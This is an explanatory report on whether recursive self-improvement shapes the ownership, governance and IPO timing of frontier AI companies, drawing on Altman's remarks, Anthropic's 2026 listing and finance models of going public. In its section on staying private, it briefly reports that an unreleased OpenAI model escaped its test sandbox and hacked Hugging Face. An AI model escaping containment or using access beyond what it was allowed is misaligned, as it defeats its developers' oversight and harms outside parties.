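# Would recursive self-improvement change who owns and governs a frontier AI company, and whether it goes public?

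## What is recursive self-improvement, and what changes when a company goes public?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces more capable AI systems, so that each advance helps produce the next. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a sufficiently capable machine could help design still more capable ones. A "takeoff" is a period in which RSI makes AI capabilities rise much faster than before. In June 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told staff that the faster a takeoff might be, the more advantageous it could be to delay selling shares to the public, according to The Star's *OpenAI expects to go public 'within the next year,' the Information reports* (2026). OpenAI's rival Anthropic nonetheless sold shares to the public five months later. Both are frontier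 AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models.

### Degrees of self-improvement

The term "recursive self-improvement" covers a wide range of arrangements. The least automated is assisted research, in which people decide what to study and how, and AI speeds up their work by taking on tasks such as writing code or finding bugs. In mostly automated research, AI also designs and runs the experiments, while people choose the goals and judge the results. The most automated is an autonomous loop, in which AI systems devise, build and test an improvement, then train a successor that repeats the process, all with little human input.

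*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risk, describes recursive self-improvement as a loop that can run through AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure together, so no single program has to rewrite its own code. The gains from one cycle must also add to the capacity for further gains, which is a stricter test than the share of the work that AI does. A company whose agents write all its code might fail this test, because it might just be doing the same research more cheaply.

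How much AI speeds up its own development depends a lot on the work it can't yet do. Suppose AI makes nine tenths of the research process instantaneous and leaves the last tenth as slow as before. The whole process then runs only ten times faster, a limit described by Amdahl's law in computer science. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of AI's part in the company's research, gives the example of human code review, which became a bottleneck as Claude, Anthropic's AI, produced more and more code. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the wider question of speed as a tension between growth in effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) and diminishing returns to research. If each gain takes much more effort than the last, AI can keep improving itself without any takeoff.

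Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says it has reached an autonomous loop. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it now had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Unlike the intern, the researcher could set its own questions and run experiments with less supervision (Kahn, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026). For now, people at OpenAI set the priorities, and more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed at least one human intervention.

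An Anthropic experiment came closer to mostly automated research. The company gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in around a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

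Company leaders usually mean the autonomous loop when they define RSI, and something weaker when they report progress. Anthropic defines RSI as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that "we are not there yet". Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, has the same thing in mind when predicting in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that, by the end of 2028, people will more likely than not be able to tell an AI system to make a better version of itself and leave it to do so. Yet the same article also applies the term to the "early signs" Anthropic already sees of AI speeding up AI research, which is assisted research.

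OpenAI also uses the term in different senses. The company writes of "full RSI", which it does not yet know how to reach safely, and of its current "progress toward RSI". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, uses the term in *An Alien Mind* (2026) for machines taking a larger and larger role in their own development, and wants people to stay part of the process. In 2025, Altman called AI-assisted research a "larval version" of RSI and distinguished it from a system that updates its own code autonomously (Fortune, 2025). The Star's reporters interpret his June remark about delay as referring to AI that creates new AI on its own, which fits the word "takeoff" better than assisted research does.

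The ambiguity matters for corporate decisions because a company that gives recursive self-improvement as a reason to wait could mean assisted research, which already happens, or an autonomous loop, which is a disputed forecast. The newsletter article *RSI Is the New AGI* cites several doubters, including Matthew Barnett, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who pointed to bottlenecks in data and computing power.

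### Private and listed companies

A private company has shares that don't trade on a public exchange. It raises money by negotiating directly with investors, such as venture funds and other companies, and it files no regular public reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of share offerings and company reporting. Its employees often hold shares they can't easily sell. One remedy is a tender offer, in which buyers offer existing holders a fixed price for their shares. Altman told staff in June to expect one soon at $687.69 a share.

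A listed company's shares trade on an exchange, where almost anyone can buy them. It is also called a public company, which doesn't mean that the state owns it. The company can return to that market to raise more money, but in exchange it must publish audited accounts every year and unaudited ones every quarter, and promptly disclose certain major events.

A company can take on part of that duty just by growing. US law generally requires a company with more than $10 million in assets to start reporting once it has 2,000 shareholders of record, or 500 who don't qualify as wealthy or professional investors. Employees who received their shares as pay don't count. *Sam Altman was ‘0%’ excited to be a CEO* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI would eventually "cross all of the shareholder limits," which seems to refer to such rules.

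### How an IPO works

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. Anthropic's took a little under six months from the first announcement to the first trade.

A company usually begins the process of going public by confidentially submitting a draft of its S-1, the registration statement that includes the prospectus for investors. Anthropic disclosed that it had done this on 1 June 2026 and OpenAI followed on 8 June, according to Fortune's *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026). Submitting a draft doesn't commit a company to going public. Anthropic described its own as "the option to go public after the SEC completes its review", and had not set a price or a number of shares. During the review, SEC staff send comments and the company revises the document, often several times. The staff check whether the disclosure meets the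 rules, not whether the shares are a good investment or the company's technology is safe.

The company must then file the S-1 publicly at least 15 days before the roadshow, the meetings in which executives and the underwriters (the banks managing the sale) pitch the shares to large investors. The public S-1 gives most outsiders their first look at the company's audited accounts and voting arrangements. Anthropic launched its roadshow on 10 November, proposing to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, 2026).

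Demand evidently far exceeded that. On 18 November the SEC declared the registration statement effective, which allowed the sale to go ahead, and Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each. The total was $81.3 billion, the largest IPO in history according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). About $79.4 billion of that, before underwriters' fees, was for shares sold by Anthropic, and about $2 billion was for shares sold by existing holders. The underwriters also received a 30-day option to buy another 147 million shares.

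Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. They opened at $111.50 and closed at just over $97, 17% above the IPO price, as Stan reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). Anthropic received none of that gain, because buyers pay other investors once trading starts. A higher price helps the company mainly when it next sells shares or uses them to pay staff.

### Owning shares and controlling votes

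An ordinary share gives its holder a claim on the company's profits and a vote on who sits on its board. Companies can separate the two. Suppose the founders hold 10 of a company's 100 shares, with ten votes per share, while everyone else gets one vote per share. The founders then cast 100 of the 190 votes, about 53%, so they can choose the board with a claim on only a tenth of the profits. Stock exchanges call a listed company "controlled" when one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors, and they exempt it from some of their governance rules.

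An IPO can therefore raise a lot of money while transferring very little control. When Anthropic's shares reached $114.99 on the first day of trading, CBS News put the company's value at more than $2 trillion, which implies at least 17 billion shares. The 980 million shares offered in the IPO were less than 6% of that total. Regardless of who owns the shares, most of Anthropic's board is generally elected by a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company.

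Control can also be separate from ownership in a company that hasn't gone public. Rogelberg reports that OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left Microsoft with 27% of the company and OpenAI's founding nonprofit with a stake worth $130 billion. The two stakes were about the same size, but only the nonprofit controls the company.

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Directors of an ordinary corporation may consider employees or the public, but ultimately for the shareholders' sake. PBC directors have more room to turn down profit, and a PBC can still go public. The PBC form doesn't set how much weight each interest gets, and it doesn't give the people affected a vote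 or a right to sue over the balance. Altman has defended OpenAI's "incredibly complicated structure", a for-profit company under a nonprofit, on related grounds. In an interview covered in Ma's *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (2026), Altman said the company needs to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders".

### Where the main developers stand

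Of the five main US developers, only OpenAI was still private in December 2026. In the same September interview, Altman ruled out going public that year, citing "everything happening with safety".

| Developer | Status in December 2026 | Main dates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Listed | Announced its draft S-1 on 1 June 2026; priced at $83 on 18 November; trading from 19 November |
| OpenAI | Private | Announced its confidential draft S-1 on 8 June 2026 |
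| SpaceX, with xAI | Listed | IPO in June 2026 |
| Alphabet, parent of Google | Listed | IPO in 2004, as Google |
| Meta | Listed | IPO in 2012, as Facebook |

The listed companies differ considerably as investments. Alphabet and Meta pay for AI research largely with advertising revenue, and SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, also launches rockets. Anthropic's business is almost entirely AI development. CBS News puts the SpaceX offering at $75 billion, while Ma puts it at $85 billion. An underwriters' option like Anthropic's, which was 15% of the offering, would roughly explain the gap, though neither outlet gives this explanation.

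Self-improvement raises three separate questions for these companies: whether to list, who controls the company, and what outsiders can see. Altman's remark addressed the first. Control is separate from listing because founders can keep their votes through an IPO, and a private company can rearrange control whenever its owners agree. A listing brings legally enforceable duties to disclose, but those duties exist to inform investors, who may not need to know what a safety researcher or a government would ask. Private companies also publish some information. OpenAI was private when it released figures in September on how far AI agents had taken over its research, and it chose what to measure and when to release it. It has said that it will keep reporting, and that the law should require every developer to track its progress toward RSI in public.

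## Why might fast self-improvement make a company stay private?

Altman said in June 2026 that OpenAI should stay private because of the speed of a possible takeoff, and by September his reason was the safety work the company still had to do. He barely explained the first reason. Four mechanisms could explain why a fast takeoff would favor staying private, but Altman mentioned only one of them, pressure from a falling share price. The other three are inferred from economics and from how public markets work.

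### What Altman said

Altman gave his June reason for delay in a Slack message to staff, which the technology news site The Information reported on 10 June. PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’* quotes it most fully. He wrote that "technology and the world may change in surprising ways" during a fast takeoff, and that a company might be better off private while that happened, but he didn't say why. He also wrote that OpenAI's need for money to pay for computing could bring the IPO forward. OpenAI was just as unspecific in its public statement that week, in which it referred to "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company" and called the choice "a complicated set of tradeoffs".

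A company might stay private so that it can slow down for safety. In a podcast interview at the start of September, Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*, Altman explained why OpenAI had slowed some of its frontier research and delayed a major training run. It did so after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test a model, and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. 许's *Altman谈下一代模型* ("Altman on the next-generation model"), written for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, summarises what appears to be the same interview. It reports that Altman leaned towards delaying the IPO if recursive self-improvement came early, because a listed company that had to pause training, or do anything else that cost it revenue in the short run, would face heavy pressure from its share price. It also reports that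 Altman had once thought superintelligence was a long way off but now thought it might come soon. The summary is a paraphrase in Chinese, so Altman's exact words may have been milder or stronger, but it is the clearest explanation Altman has given of how self-improvement could delay an IPO.

Ten days later, in the Fortune interview in which he ruled out going public in 2026, Altman called it "an ill-advised moment to go public". In the quoted remarks, he talks about safety work and doesn't mention takeoff speed. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) reported that he was "happy to be able to do that as a private company". Public mood may have mattered too. The researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic that week with a public warning about AI, and Altman told Fortune that the timing would depend partly on "what the moment is like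 in society with this technology".

Safety work and a fast takeoff are separate reasons to stay private. A company can have a lot of safety work to do even if its AI never speeds up its own development, and a takeoff could be a reason to stay private even if the AI were perfectly safe. The podcast connects the two reasons, since a company might need to stop and check what it has built more often in a faster takeoff.

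### Giving secrets to rivals

A company might stay private because it can't tell the public about its progress without also telling its competitors. The economists Sudipto Bhattacharya and Jay Ritter modelled this problem in *Innovation and Communication* (1983). In their model, a company needs outside money to finish an innovation, but investors can't see how far it has got. The company can convince them by revealing some of what it knows, but its rivals learn the same things and become more likely to finish first. It therefore reveals part of its knowledge, and investors use the amount it reveals to judge how much it's holding back.

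Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer will be worth $1 trillion once it has raised the $50 billion it needs, but investors who can't see its new training method would value it at only $500 billion. If it keeps the method secret, it has to sell a 10% stake, and its existing owners keep 90% of $1 trillion, or $900 billion. If it reveals the method, investors pay a fair price and the existing owners keep everything except the $50 billion, or $950 billion, minus any damage from rivals copying the method. Revealing it is worthwhile only if that damage is less than $50 billion.

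Fast self-improvement could make that damage much larger. If each generation of AI helps to build the next, a head start may grow, and a rival that copies the method would get the same growth. If a leak cost $200 billion, the owners in the example would keep only $750 billion and would do much better by staying quiet.

Bhattacharya and Ritter were writing about raising money in general. Applying their argument to staying private depends on confidentiality agreements. A developer can show its method to a few private investors who promise not to pass it on, but its rivals will learn anything it tells the stock market. A large private funding round therefore solves much of the problem, although big investors often own stakes in several AI companies and some, like Microsoft, build AI themselves. Founder voting control doesn't help, because disclosure duties are the same whoever holds the votes.

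The secrecy argument is weaker still because no securities rule makes a listed company publish its training methods, and it can usually black out sensitive details in the contracts it files. Rivals would see coarser information, such as spending and profit margins, though even that might be useful during a takeoff. If a company suddenly moved computing power from paying customers to its own research, competitors might guess that self-improvement had started to work. But OpenAI published its September figures on research automation, so it evidently doesn't regard its general rate of progress as a secret worth protecting. Secrecy is therefore an unlikely explanation for its delay in going public.

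### Statements that go out of date

Altman's phrase about the world changing "in surprising ways" better fits another reason to stay private. A listed company has to describe its business and risks at fixed intervals, and a takeoff could make one description wrong before the next is due. For example, a newly listed company has until mid-May to report on the quarter that ended on 31 March. Its next quarterly report isn't due until mid-August, when the March figures are four and a half months old. That delay hardly matters for a cement company, but if an AI developer in a takeoff said in May that its systems couldn't yet run a research project alone, the statement could be false by July.

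The company can publish updates between reports, but each one takes up lawyers' and executives' time and gives investors another statement to sue over. The IPO carries extra risk because the main US legal protection for honest forecasts that turn out wrong doesn't cover forecasts made in an IPO.

Pricing also gives a company a reason to delay its IPO, but only if insiders expect more from a fast takeoff than the market does. An IPO sells a large block of shares at a price set on one day. If the company's leaders believe a takeoff is close and investors don't, the company sells those shares at a price the leaders consider too low. If investors expect more than the leaders do, the leaders should want to sell as soon as possible.

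The obvious remedies don't work very well here. Founder control doesn't make a forecast more accurate, and redacting an outdated forecast leaves investors without guidance. Like a public offering, a private round fixes a price, but it has few enough investors that they can negotiate terms for what happens if things change, such as paying in instalments as the company reaches agreed milestones. They can also ask the chief executive directly what has changed.

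### Room for research to fail

Daniel Ferreira, Gustavo Manso and André Silva offered a different argument for private ownership in *Incentives to Innovate and the Decision to Go Public or Private* (2014). In their model, it is best for a company to be public when it exploits ideas already known to work and private when it explores new ones. This is because outsiders know less about a private company, so its insiders can sell early at a decent price if the research goes badly. The result does not depend on private owners being more patient.

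In another example with invented numbers, a company has two rounds of research, and a success in either round pays $100 million. Its familiar method succeeds half the time, so using it twice pays $100 million on average. A new method has a 40% chance of working. If it works in the first round, it will work again in the second, and if it fails, the company goes back to the familiar method. Exploring the new method therefore pays $40 million on average in the first round. The second round is then worth $100 million after a success and $50 million after a failure, which averages $70 million. The total is $110 million, compared with $100 million from the familiar method, so owners who stay to the end should explore.

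Now suppose the company is listed and insiders can sell their stake between the rounds. Investors can see whether the first round succeeded, but not which method the company used. If they believe it is exploring, they will pay $100 million for the second round after a success and $50 million after a failure. That tempts an insider to use the familiar method secretly. It earns $50 million on average in the first round, and half the time the insider can then sell the second round for $100 million when it is worth only $50 million. The average total is $125 million, which is more than exploring earns. Investors who suspect this will offer less after a success, which weakens the temptation, but they still can't rely on the company to explore every time.

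In a private company, investors don't see the first result, so they offer the same price whether the research succeeded or failed. They know some insiders sell because they need cash and the others sell because the research failed. If one insider in six needs cash, the fair price is $55 million. Playing safe then brings in $50 million from the first round and $55 million from the sale, for a total of $105 million. Exploring still brings in $110 million on average, because most insiders keep their stake after a success and sell it after a failure. Insiders make more by exploring because the buyer takes on part of the loss when the research fails.

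OpenAI's tender offers look a bit like that early sale. In June staff could expect the same price whether or not the latest experiments had worked, and few outsiders knew the results. But OpenAI's large investors know far more than the outsiders in the model. Fraud law also covers private share sales, so insiders who sell while hiding a known failure take a legal risk. And Altman, the chief executive, owns no shares in OpenAI, so any such incentive would affect staff and investors much more than him.

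A bigger difficulty in applying the model to RSI is that a takeoff could count as either kind of research. If a company is still looking for a way to automate research and most of its attempts fail, it is exploring, and the model favours private ownership. If it has found a loop that works and mainly needs more computers to run it, it is exploiting a known idea, and the model favours listing. Altman said that a faster takeoff favours delay, but on this model a takeoff that is already under way could favour listing.

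Founder voting control does little to provide the same benefit, because votes don't stop anyone from selling early. A long ban on insider sales would do more. Redaction would help only if it hid the research results themselves. A large private round can provide the full benefit if it includes buyers for the shares of staff who want to leave.

### Changing plans without a falling share price

Altman described a simpler mechanism in the podcast. Suppose a developer's newest model behaves in ways its staff don't understand, and they want to stop a training run for three months. In a private company, the chief executive needs the support of the board and perhaps a few large investors. In a listed company, shareholders wouldn't get a vote on the pause either, because US law leaves such decisions to the board, but they can sell their shares. If the pause cuts the value of a $1 trillion company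 by 30%, raising $50 billion means selling 7.1% of the company instead of 5%. Staff who hold shares also become poorer and may leave. Both effects discourage pausing, and the company might need to pause several times a year during a fast takeoff.

A private company doesn't escape these costs entirely. If the pause loses it customers, its share price will reflect that at the next funding round or tender offer. But it gains time, because it may have finished the safety work and resumed training before anyone sets a new price.

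OpenAI's slowdown is some evidence that this freedom is real. While private, it delayed a major training run and moved a lot of computing power to safety work. But according to 许, Altman said that OpenAI's existing models could support its products and revenue even if it released no new ones. If so, the pause lost OpenAI little revenue, and shareholders would have had little reason to sell even if the company had been public.

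Altman's later remarks weaken this mechanism further. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) reports that when Vanity Fair asked him about a possible drop in OpenAI's share price, he replied "then it falls". This is easier for Altman to say because he has no shares. But if he means it, he wouldn't feel the pressure that was supposed to justify staying private, and that pressure would have to come from staff, lenders and future investors instead.

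Founder control would stop angry shareholders from replacing the board. OpenAI already has something similar, since a nonprofit controls it, and could try to keep that arrangement after an IPO. Neither form of control can stop the share price from falling. Redaction wouldn't help much either, because investors are probably entitled to know about a pause big enough to hurt revenue. The best protection is enough cash to avoid selling shares while they're cheap. A large private round provides that, but so does a large IPO. Anthropic raised enough from its own to ignore its share price for some time.

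Private ownership has a clearer advantage when a change of plan alters the company itself. Merging with a competitor, for example, would normally require a shareholder vote, which a company with a few large shareholders can arrange faster than one with millions of small ones. Altman told Fortune that OpenAI had to work out "how the industry and governments can work together". That could conceivably lead to changes as large as a merger, though Altman has not said so.

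### Other explanations for OpenAI's delay

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to delay going public. The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering* reported in June that Anthropic's growth looked stronger, that OpenAI was still burning cash, and that going public risked a lower valuation. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI lost nearly $7 billion on revenue of $5.7 billion, according to the investment research firm PitchBook (2026). Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on large language models, compared with OpenAI's 27%.

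A second report, from the third quarter, is more specific about the decision. PitchBook (2026) describes OpenAI's management as choosing between a $1 trillion valuation in 2027 and a lower one straight away, and gives market volatility as the stated reason for waiting. It ranks four other factors above volatility:

- SpaceX's shares had lost about a third of their value since their peak, which raised doubts about how long small investors' enthusiasm would last.
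- OpenAI would have had to show its full-year losses for 2025 beside Anthropic's first profit.
- OpenAI had already changed its account of how much it planned to spend.
- Nothing was forcing the company to set a price.

RSI isn't among them. Waiting also carried a commercial risk. Morningstar's *OpenAI missed multiple revenue targets* (2026) had already predicted that OpenAI might not list in 2026, but warned that the longer it waited, the more likely Anthropic and the data company Databricks were to set the standard by which investors judged OpenAI. Anthropic's listing in November has made that more likely.

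OpenAI's timetable is also hard to reconcile with safety as the main cause. In December 2025, six months before the message about takeoff, Altman said he was "0%" excited about running a public company and that being public would be "really annoying" in some ways. Two months earlier, Reuters had reported that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, was aiming for a listing in 2027 (Fortune, 2025). By June 2026, Reuters was reporting that the shares could start trading as early as September, according to The Standard. On 20 August, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reported that Friar had told staff to expect a listing in 2027, or earlier if growth held up. So 2027 was the default again three weeks before Altman told Fortune that safety ruled out 2026, and the condition for listing sooner was commercial. At most, the safety argument ruled out an early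 listing that already looked doubtful.

Some commentators think the safety concerns are genuine but convenient. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, called them "deeply valid" but wondered whether apocalyptic fears about the future are easier to discuss than present problems. Albergotti (2026), in *The real reason not to IPO*, rejected the theory, popular in parts of Silicon Valley and Washington, that the wave of alarm about AI was a coordinated "psyop". Albergotti also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were once essentially research laboratories, with no revenue models or Wall Street analysts to worry about. Attachment to that way of working would be a reason to stay private regardless of the speed of takeoff, and would fit Altman's 2025 remarks.

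OpenAI says that business is good and that it's in no hurry to go public. Altman told Fortune that "we don't feel pressure on that". Friar said at a conference on 8 September that revenue from business customers had grown 32% from June to July, and that overall annualised revenue had grown 20% (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). Those are very fast rates for a single month, but one month's growth is little evidence of whether OpenAI can catch up with Anthropic or stop losing money.

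The commercial explanation is probably stronger for 2026, because it accounts for the timing without RSI. It doesn't rule out the others, and Altman did raise takeoff speed in June, when investors still expected a quick listing. The coming year could show which explanation matters more. If OpenAI lists as soon as it can get a $1 trillion valuation, even though its research is speeding up, takeoff can't have been much of an obstacle. Altman's reasons will look much more important if the company could get that valuation and still stays private.

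### OpenAI's plans and private funding

OpenAI has not announced a date, though Estrada describes an IPO as possible in 2027 or later.

Private investors have so far given OpenAI enough money to put off going public. By April 2026 it had closed a $122 billion funding round at a valuation of $852 billion (Olson, 2026, *OpenAI Is Ignoring a Secret Weapon for its IPO*). The round was about one and a half times what Anthropic raised in its IPO. According to Garfinkle, investors have put more than $180 billion into OpenAI over the years. The money will not last indefinitely, since OpenAI projects that its operations will consume $63 billion in 2027 alone.

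A company could also raise money by borrowing. Rao (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs*, reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's bankers were pressing them in September to get investment-grade credit ratings quickly. A good rating would make it cheaper to sell bonds. If OpenAI sold them only to large institutions, it could raise money without taking on most of a listed company's duty to report to the public.

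## When would the need for money outweigh the case for waiting?

Altman told staff in June that a fast takeoff would be a reason to delay OpenAI's IPO, but that the company's need for computing could bring it forward. A company that expects a takeoff will usually want to buy more computers beforehand, because self-improving AI runs on them. Whether it should sell shares to the public to pay for them depends on how much it would lose by waiting, and on whether its insiders expect more from a takeoff than public investors do.

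### The computing bill

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, gave the cost of computing as the main reason to go public. Three days after Anthropic announced its draft S-1, she told a conference that frontier companies "are just going to need access to capital" and that the public market suited them well, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic President Says Training Costs Drive AI Companies Toward Public Market* (2026).

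By early November, Anthropic had signed purchase agreements and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), about $70 billion is due in the year to September 2027 and a total of about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Payments therefore average about $116 billion a year between those dates. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

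The total could shrink, because agreements worth about $214 billion either include a right to terminate or don't begin until certain conditions are met. But some of the long contracts require Anthropic to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it. The total could also grow, because the company expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements that set no fixed amount.

Revenue can pay for part of this. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported quarterly revenue of $17 billion and operating expenses of $17.5 billion. Four quarters at that level would bring in $68 billion, a little under 60% of the later annual computing bill, and Anthropic would also have to pay its staff. Revenue grew by 47% that quarter, so the company may well close the gap without outside money. But if growth stalls, it will still have to pay most of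 the bills.

Waiting to commit to long-term computing contracts is also expensive. Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss to the $5 billion it spent on computing under short-term contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under contracts lasting several years (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A supplier that builds a data centre for one customer wants to know that the customer can still pay in ten years, and a large cash balance is good evidence of that. Raising money early may therefore help a company get cheaper computing as well as more of it.

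### How much private investors can supply

Private investors have supplied more money than many people thought possible. In May 2026 they put $65 billion into Anthropic at a valuation of $965 billion. About $15 billion of that came from large cloud companies that had already promised it. The investors Anthropic lists include large fund managers such as Fidelity and Blackstone, and Singapore's sovereign wealth funds. OpenAI's $122 billion private round was bigger than any IPO in history.

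Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said in April that the public markets are "much bigger than the private markets", Fortune reported. The analyst Nate Elliott argued in the same article that OpenAI "doesn't have a lot of other places to look" for the sums it needs. Few funds can tie up billions of dollars in shares they can't easily sell. US mutual funds that let customers withdraw money every day may put no more than 15% of their assets into hard-to-sell investments, and stock index funds generally buy only listed shares. A private company can raise a very large sum once or twice, but it has to raise any further money from much the same investors.

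Some of the remaining private money comes from suppliers, often with conditions. Anthropic's November IPO came to $93.5 billion after the underwriters used their whole option to buy extra shares, according to final figures from Anthropic (2026). Anthropic received $91.6 billion of that. That month it also sold $26 billion of shares privately, at the IPO price, to seven technology companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC.

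Zinner (2026) points out in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Google and AMD had already promised $12.5 billion of this money under earlier financing agreements. AMD, for example, had agreed to buy shares as Anthropic received AMD's chips and started using them. AMD bought some of those shares at the IPO, before the chips were in place, so it will pay correspondingly less later. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion after fees, so the sale added about $105 billion to the money it could already count on. That would pay for about 11 months of computing at the average rate for late 2027 to 2030.

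### Staff who want to sell

Tender offers give the staff of a private company only an occasional chance to sell their shares, because the company has to organise each one and find buyers. The company also usually limits how much each person can sell. After an IPO, staff can sell on any trading day once their lock-up ends. A lock-up is an agreement not to sell for a set period, commonly up to six months.

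Anthropic's shareholders had an unusual reason to want a market for their shares, because many of them plan to give the money away. A charity can own private shares, but it can't fund much with them until it sells them. The seven founders say they will donate 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the IPO price, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). A new charitable fund, staff pledges and the company's matching donations could together provide $156 billion.

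A takeoff could make staff either more or less eager to sell their shares. Those who expect it to make the company far more valuable will want to keep theirs, while those who expect it to be dangerous or chaotic may want to sell some beforehand.

### The shareholder limit

The law can also require a company to report publicly, whether or not it wants to raise money. In *Sam Altman says he’s ‘0%’ excited to be CEO*, Rogelberg (2025) quotes Altman giving two reasons for an eventual IPO: OpenAI's need for "lots of capital" and the shareholder limits. These limits appear to be those in Section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act, which requires a company to start reporting once it has 2,000 holders of record, or 500 who aren't wealthy or professional investors. Holders are counted on the last day of the company's financial year, and a company that has reached either limit then has 120 days to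 register its shares with the SEC.

A holder of record is a name on the company's list of shareholders. A fund that invests on behalf of 5,000 people normally counts as one holder, unless it exists mainly to avoid the rule. A company that sells shares only to large funds can therefore grow very large without reaching the limit.

The rule was stricter when the limit was 500 holders and it lacked today's broad exemption for staff paid in shares. Google passed 500 holders in 2003. It filed its S-1 on 29 April 2004, the deadline for registering, and its founders told investors that the deadline had hastened their decision to go public. Facebook was approaching the limit before its IPO in 2012, the year Congress raised it to 2,000.

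Section 12(g) requires a company that crosses the limit to publish accounts like a listed company's, but not to sell shares or join an exchange, so the company receives no new money. Its rivals can read those accounts, and its descriptions of its business can go out of date between reports, so it loses two of the possible advantages of being private. It still has no daily share price, which was the advantage Altman described most clearly. Once a company is in that position, an IPO has fewer added disadvantages, and the money it would raise makes it more attractive.

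### Raising money before a rival does

*Technological Innovation and Initial Public Offerings* (Vojislav Maksimovic and Pegaret Pichler, 2001) models how competition affects the choice between private money and a public offering for companies in a new industry. Public money is cheaper, but the offering shows potential rivals how profitable the industry might be. A company that raises money and invests early can discourage others from entering, but someone else may invent a better technology that makes its investment obsolete. High development costs and a low risk of obsolescence favour going public early.

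The costs of frontier AI fit that description. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) judged that Anthropic led OpenAI and SpaceX. It said the lead might not last, partly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI infrastructure. SpaceX raised about as much in its IPO that month. A developer that raised nothing in 2026 would have been competing for chips with companies that had just raised tens of billions of dollars.

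It's harder to say how self-improvement changes the risk of being overtaken. If the first company to afford a certain amount of computing gets a head start that keeps growing, companies have a strong reason to raise money before their rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's plan roughly that way. But automated research might also discover a way to train AI with far fewer computers. A rival could then catch up, while the company that invested early would still owe years of payments for data centres it no longer needed. In the model, that possibility is a reason to wait.

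If two developers both hurry to raise money, they might also sell shares earlier than they wanted to without either gaining on the other.

### The cost of selling too early

The main financial argument for waiting comes from Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf's *Corporate Financing and Investment Decisions When Firms Have Information That Investors Do Not Have* (1984). In their model, managers act for existing shareholders and know more than investors about what the company is worth. They have a profitable project but must sell shares to pay for it. If investors undervalue the company by enough, existing shareholders may lose more from the sale of underpriced shares than they gain from the project, in which case the managers turn the project down.

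Investors know that companies are more likely to sell shares when the shares are overpriced, so they offer less to any company that announces a sale. Economists call this adverse selection. It also occurs in the used-car market, where the owners most eager to sell tend to have the worst cars. A company can avoid it by using its own cash, or by borrowing if it can do so safely.

Suppose a company raises $80 billion in an IPO that values it at $1.5 trillion, including the new money, so the buyers get 5.33% of the company. These numbers are invented but close to Anthropic's. Suppose also that next year the company will be worth $3 trillion if a takeoff comes and $1 trillion if it doesn't. If we ignore interest and any extra return investors want for taking risk, the IPO price implies a 25% chance of takeoff, because a quarter of $3 trillion plus three quarters of $1 trillion is $1.5 trillion.

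The company's insiders have seen its latest research and think the chance is 50%. They therefore value the company at $2 trillion, and the shares it is selling for $80 billion at $106.7 billion. By their estimate, selling now costs the existing owners $26.7 billion.

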